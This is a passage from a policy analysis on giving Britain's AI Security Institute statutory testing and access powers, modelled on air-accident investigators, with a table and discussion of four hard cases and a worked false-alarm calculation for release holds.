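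Testing rules go out of date quickly. A law written in 2023 might have set a budget for hacking tests that was too small to reveal most of what agents can do in 2026. The Tony Blair Institute sensibly proposes keeping thresholds, test methods and the details of access out of the act and letting expert bodies set them. But an act with few details gives ministers a lot of discretion, which is what Smith dislikes about the October amendment. Parliament could limit the discretion by requiring consultation, published reasons and a right of appeal.

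**A testing body will learn less if it can punish companies.** Engineers who think a remark may lead to a fine will ask a lawyer before they say anything. This is a good reason not to give AISI the power to issue fines or decide on releases. It is a weaker reason to deny AISI a right of access, because engineers have much less to fear from an inspector who cannot punish anyone.

### What air-accident investigators can and cannot do

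Aviation has had inspectors with legal powers for decades. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) is part of the Department for Transport, but the law requires it to work independently. After a crash, its inspectors have a legal right to reach the site, take the flight recorders, question witnesses and obtain documents from the airline and the manufacturer, and obstructing them is an offence.

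Britain's air accident investigators cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or change a rule. Their only purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. They make safety recommendations, which nobody has to follow, although the recipient normally has 90 days to explain what it will do. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the airlines. Similarly, in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates. The board counts more than 80% of its recommendations as adopted.

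This is good evidence that a technical body can have legal powers without becoming a regulator. It also suggests how to keep people willing to talk to investigators. The law restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than safety investigations, such as a prosecution, unless a court finds that the benefits outweigh the harm to those investigations. An AI law could protect interviews with a developer's staff in the same way. It would have to leave test results unprotected so that a regulator could rely on AISI's tests.

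Requiring developers to reply to AISI within 90 days would also be useful, though the deadline would have to be a few days for a model about to launch. Even if a developer did nothing, AISI would have the developer's reasons in writing, which is one of the records now missing.

The comparison with accident investigators has limits. Investigators usually begin after an accident, when nobody disputes that harm has occurred, while AISI has to persuade people about harm that has not happened. Investigators' recommendations are also influential because a regulator can turn them into rules, and Britain has no regulator for frontier models. Finally, airlines want passengers to trust flying, and a crash hurts the whole industry. An AI developer has less to lose if criminals use its model to harm somebody else.

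Aviation also has a treaty, the Chicago Convention, that covers accidents involving more than one country. The country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative. If a British-built aircraft crashes in Brazil, British investigators have a right to take part. AISI has no comparable right to examine an American model that causes damage in Britain.

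### The proposals on four hard cases

| Case | Statutory footing | Compulsory access | Release power | Separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government tells its companies to withhold a model | No help | Helps against a request, much less against an order | Can only keep the model out of Britain | Much the same, with more ways to bargain |
| A developer does no business in the country | Protects the staff who could test by other means | Almost impossible to enforce | Nothing to block | Can limit use by British organisations |
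| A developer publishes an open-weight model abroad | Protects the staff who test it | Unnecessary after publication | Too late | Can limit use in important sectors |
| Developer and tester disagree about a dangerous result | Makes it safer to publish | Provides more evidence but no decision | The tester decides | Somebody else decides |

**A foreign government tells its companies to withhold a model.** Suppose a compulsory access law had been in force in Britain when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. If the law had applied only to products on sale in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos, which only certain American organisations could use. But the public product, Fable 5.1, shared the same underlying model. A law that covered the model underneath any product sold in Britain would have given AISI a claim to test that model without Fable's extra safeguards.

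Whether the claim was of any use would then have depended on Washington. If the White House had made a request, Anthropic could have answered that British law left it no choice, which might have suited the company. But Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed an export control backed by criminal penalties, like the one in June. Britain could then have fined the company or banned Fable 5.1, and British customers would have borne much of the harm.

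An agreement between governments would deal with this case more directly. A paper from the University of Surrey, written in response to the June controls, recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Britain and the United States already had an agreement to test models jointly, so a new one would need firmer terms, such as a maximum length for any hold. The Oxford researchers want Britain to develop advanced AI with other middle powers, including Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on CERN or Airbus, which would be slower and much more expensive.

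A developer with no British customers, staff or property can ignore a British fine, but a criminal in a third country could still use its model to attack a British hospital. AISI could get an ordinary account, if the company will sell it one, or ask for help from an institute in a country where the developer does business. In such cases, money for staff and good relations with other institutes would help AISI more than legal powers.

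Legal power over an open-weight model published abroad would be useful only before publication, since AISI can test a published model anyway. Before publication, Britain has no leverage over a company such as Moonshot, but it might have some over a developer that also sells products in Britain. A power to delay that developer's publication would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats "irreversible release" as a separate gap.

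Once a dangerous model has been published, ministers could still use something like the August supplier powers to keep it out of power stations and hospitals. This would protect those services from the model behaving badly in their own systems, but not from an attacker using a downloaded copy.

**Developer and tester disagree about a dangerous result.** This is the only case in which a release power clearly adds something, and its value depends on how reliable the tests are. Imagine 100 releases, of which five are really too dangerous. The tests correctly flag 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. On average they flag

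(5 × 0.9) + (95 × 0.1) = 4.5 + 9.5 = 14

models, and about two-thirds of those are safe. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But if dangerous releases are rare, even a fairly accurate test will raise mostly false alarms.

It could still be right to act on them. In this example, a hold prevents harm 4.5 times for every 9.5 times it delays a safe model, so it is worth imposing if the harm it prevents is more than about twice the harm done by delaying a safe model. A two-week hold on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but a permanent ban on a model that is slightly too good at hacking may not.

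A short hold while both sides run more tests is therefore much easier to justify than a veto. AISI should not impose the hold itself, because it would be judging a dispute about its own work, and its staff might start to favour results that supported their earlier decisions. A regulator, or a minister who had to defend the hold in court, could impose it after hearing from both sides. Like accident investigators, AISI would need only the right to examine the evidence, publish its findings and get a reply.
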